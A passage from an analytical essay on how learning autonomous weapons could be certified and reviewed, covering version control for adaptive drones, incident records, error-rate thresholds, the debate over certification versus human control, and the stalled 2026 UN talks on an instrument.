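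The reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from attacks. Sending a drone to strike in order to find out what it has learned is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand. Reviewers in the field would need recordings or a test range, enough time to use them, and the authority to reject the new version and restore the old one.

One approval can cover a weapon that learns if its designers fix in advance how far learning can change it. For example, a munition might learn to correct its steering for wind by up to ten degrees either way. Engineers can test that whole range before the munition enters service, so whatever it learns, reviewers will already have examined how it behaves. Engineers can't do this for a munition that learns new shapes to attack, because there is no fixed range of shapes to test.

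If 50 drones each learn from their own flights, the army may have 50 different weapons by evening, too many for reviewers to examine overnight. The army could instead collect the flight data at a base, train one new version, have it reviewed and load it into all 50 drones. The drones would adapt more slowly, but a commander would know which version they were running.

### Bringing records back into the case

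The directive requires the US armed services to monitor changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. It also requires the director of operational test and evaluation to set standards for collecting data after fielding. The Senate committee's draft would add a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Such records improve the case only if somebody connects each one to a claim. Suppose the gun's governor blocks a shot at a rescue helicopter that the classifier has labelled as a drone. The gun has stayed within its limits, and a crew might file the event as a success. But it is also evidence against the classifier's claimed error rate, so the engineers should enter it in the case as a defeater. If 40 ships each record one such event in a year, no single crew would see much of a pattern, but a shared repository might show that most of the helicopters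 were unlit.

Reviewers should decide beforehand which results will suspend an approval. Suppose the case rests on the claim that the weapon makes at most one error in 1,000 encounters. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one error in the first 200 encounters is about 18 per cent, and the chance of at least two is less than 2 per cent. Two errors in those 200 encounters would therefore be strong evidence that the claim is wrong, and a rule could ground the weapon automatically at that point. A single error still needs an investigation, because its cause may recur, for example whenever the same kind of vehicle appears.

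Some records will be misleading. Crews may stop reporting near misses if they lose the use of their gun each time they report one, and the incident rate will then appear to fall. Automatic logs reduce this problem because nobody has to choose to report, but they need protection from anyone who might want to edit them after a strike goes wrong.

### Can certification replace human control?

If a weapon has passed every review and has a good record in service, it might seem unnecessary to keep a person in control when it attacks. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, made a version of this argument in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which proposed replacing the demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". People would still decide which targets are legitimate, and rigorous testing would have to show that the weapon performs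 better than people in the same situation. The argument starts from human weakness. People under stress misidentify targets and react slowly, so a tired operator with two seconds to decide may add no protection.

The Lieber Institute article gives some support to this view of operators. It warns that a person supervising several aircraft in fast combat may not exercise real judgement over any of them.

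Supporters of human control reply on legal and practical grounds. The ICRC holds that the law requires people to assess each attack in its context, but a certificate is issued before most of that context exists. A tester may have shown that a drone recognises tanks better than any crew, but could not have known that villagers would climb into a particular tank. On the practical side, Charles Ovink doubts whether any test environment resembles war closely enough for its results to show how the weapon compares with people in combat.

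Whether the weapon is more accurate than a crew can depend on how often it meets conditions that its testers did not cover. Suppose that in familiar conditions a crew makes an error in 1 engagement in 50, and the weapon in 1 in 200. In unfamiliar conditions the crew's rate rises to 1 in 20, and the weapon's to 1 in 5. If 5 per cent of engagements are unfamiliar, the weapon is wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time and the crew about 2.2 per cent. If 20 per cent are unfamiliar, the weapon is wrong 4.4 per cent of the time and the crew 2.6 per cent. Their error rates are equal when about 9 per cent of engagements are unfamiliar.

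Certification therefore supports the use of the warship's gun, which covers 70 degrees of sea for three hours, better than it supports the use of a munition circling near a village. Even for the gun, certification addresses only accuracy, not the commander's duty to call off an attack when the facts change.

### No common standard before 2028

The review conference of the UN weapons convention ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement on how much human control the law requires, or even on what evidence a review should contain. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.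 But the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent it.

Løvold describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The mandate lets the talks continue, but the instrument also needs consensus, so any state that blocked the stronger wording can do the same to stronger rules.

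Until at least 2028, each state will therefore keep setting its own standard of evidence. One government could reject a drone because nobody had tested it near civilian traffic, while another could buy the same drone with the same test results. NATO members could agree on a common format for trial results without waiting for the UN. The format would include the number of encounters, the conditions and the software version, and each country's lawyers would still reach their own conclusions.

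### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews, and they have a military reason to keep them secret, because an enemy who knew the conditions in which a classifier fails could use them to fool it. The White House memorandum provides for a classified annex, and for standard test methods that agencies will publish only "where appropriate". According to the Lieber Institute article, companies' proprietary algorithms also limit how thoroughly even the government's own reviewers can examine the software.

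Legislators can get a little more information than the public. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, reproduces a US provision on giving notice of these waivers. Legislators can learn from such a notice that a weapon skipped a review, but not what the review would have found.

A government could publish more without revealing how a weapon recognises its targets. From a statement such as "300 independent encounters with civilian vehicles, no errors", anyone could calculate an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the error rate and ask whether that is good enough for a busy road. Adding that none of the encounters took place in fog would make the statement more honest, but it would also help the enemy. Inspectors with security clearance could examine such details, provided they answered to neither the manufacturer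 nor the armed service that wants the weapon and were free to announce that a case had failed.
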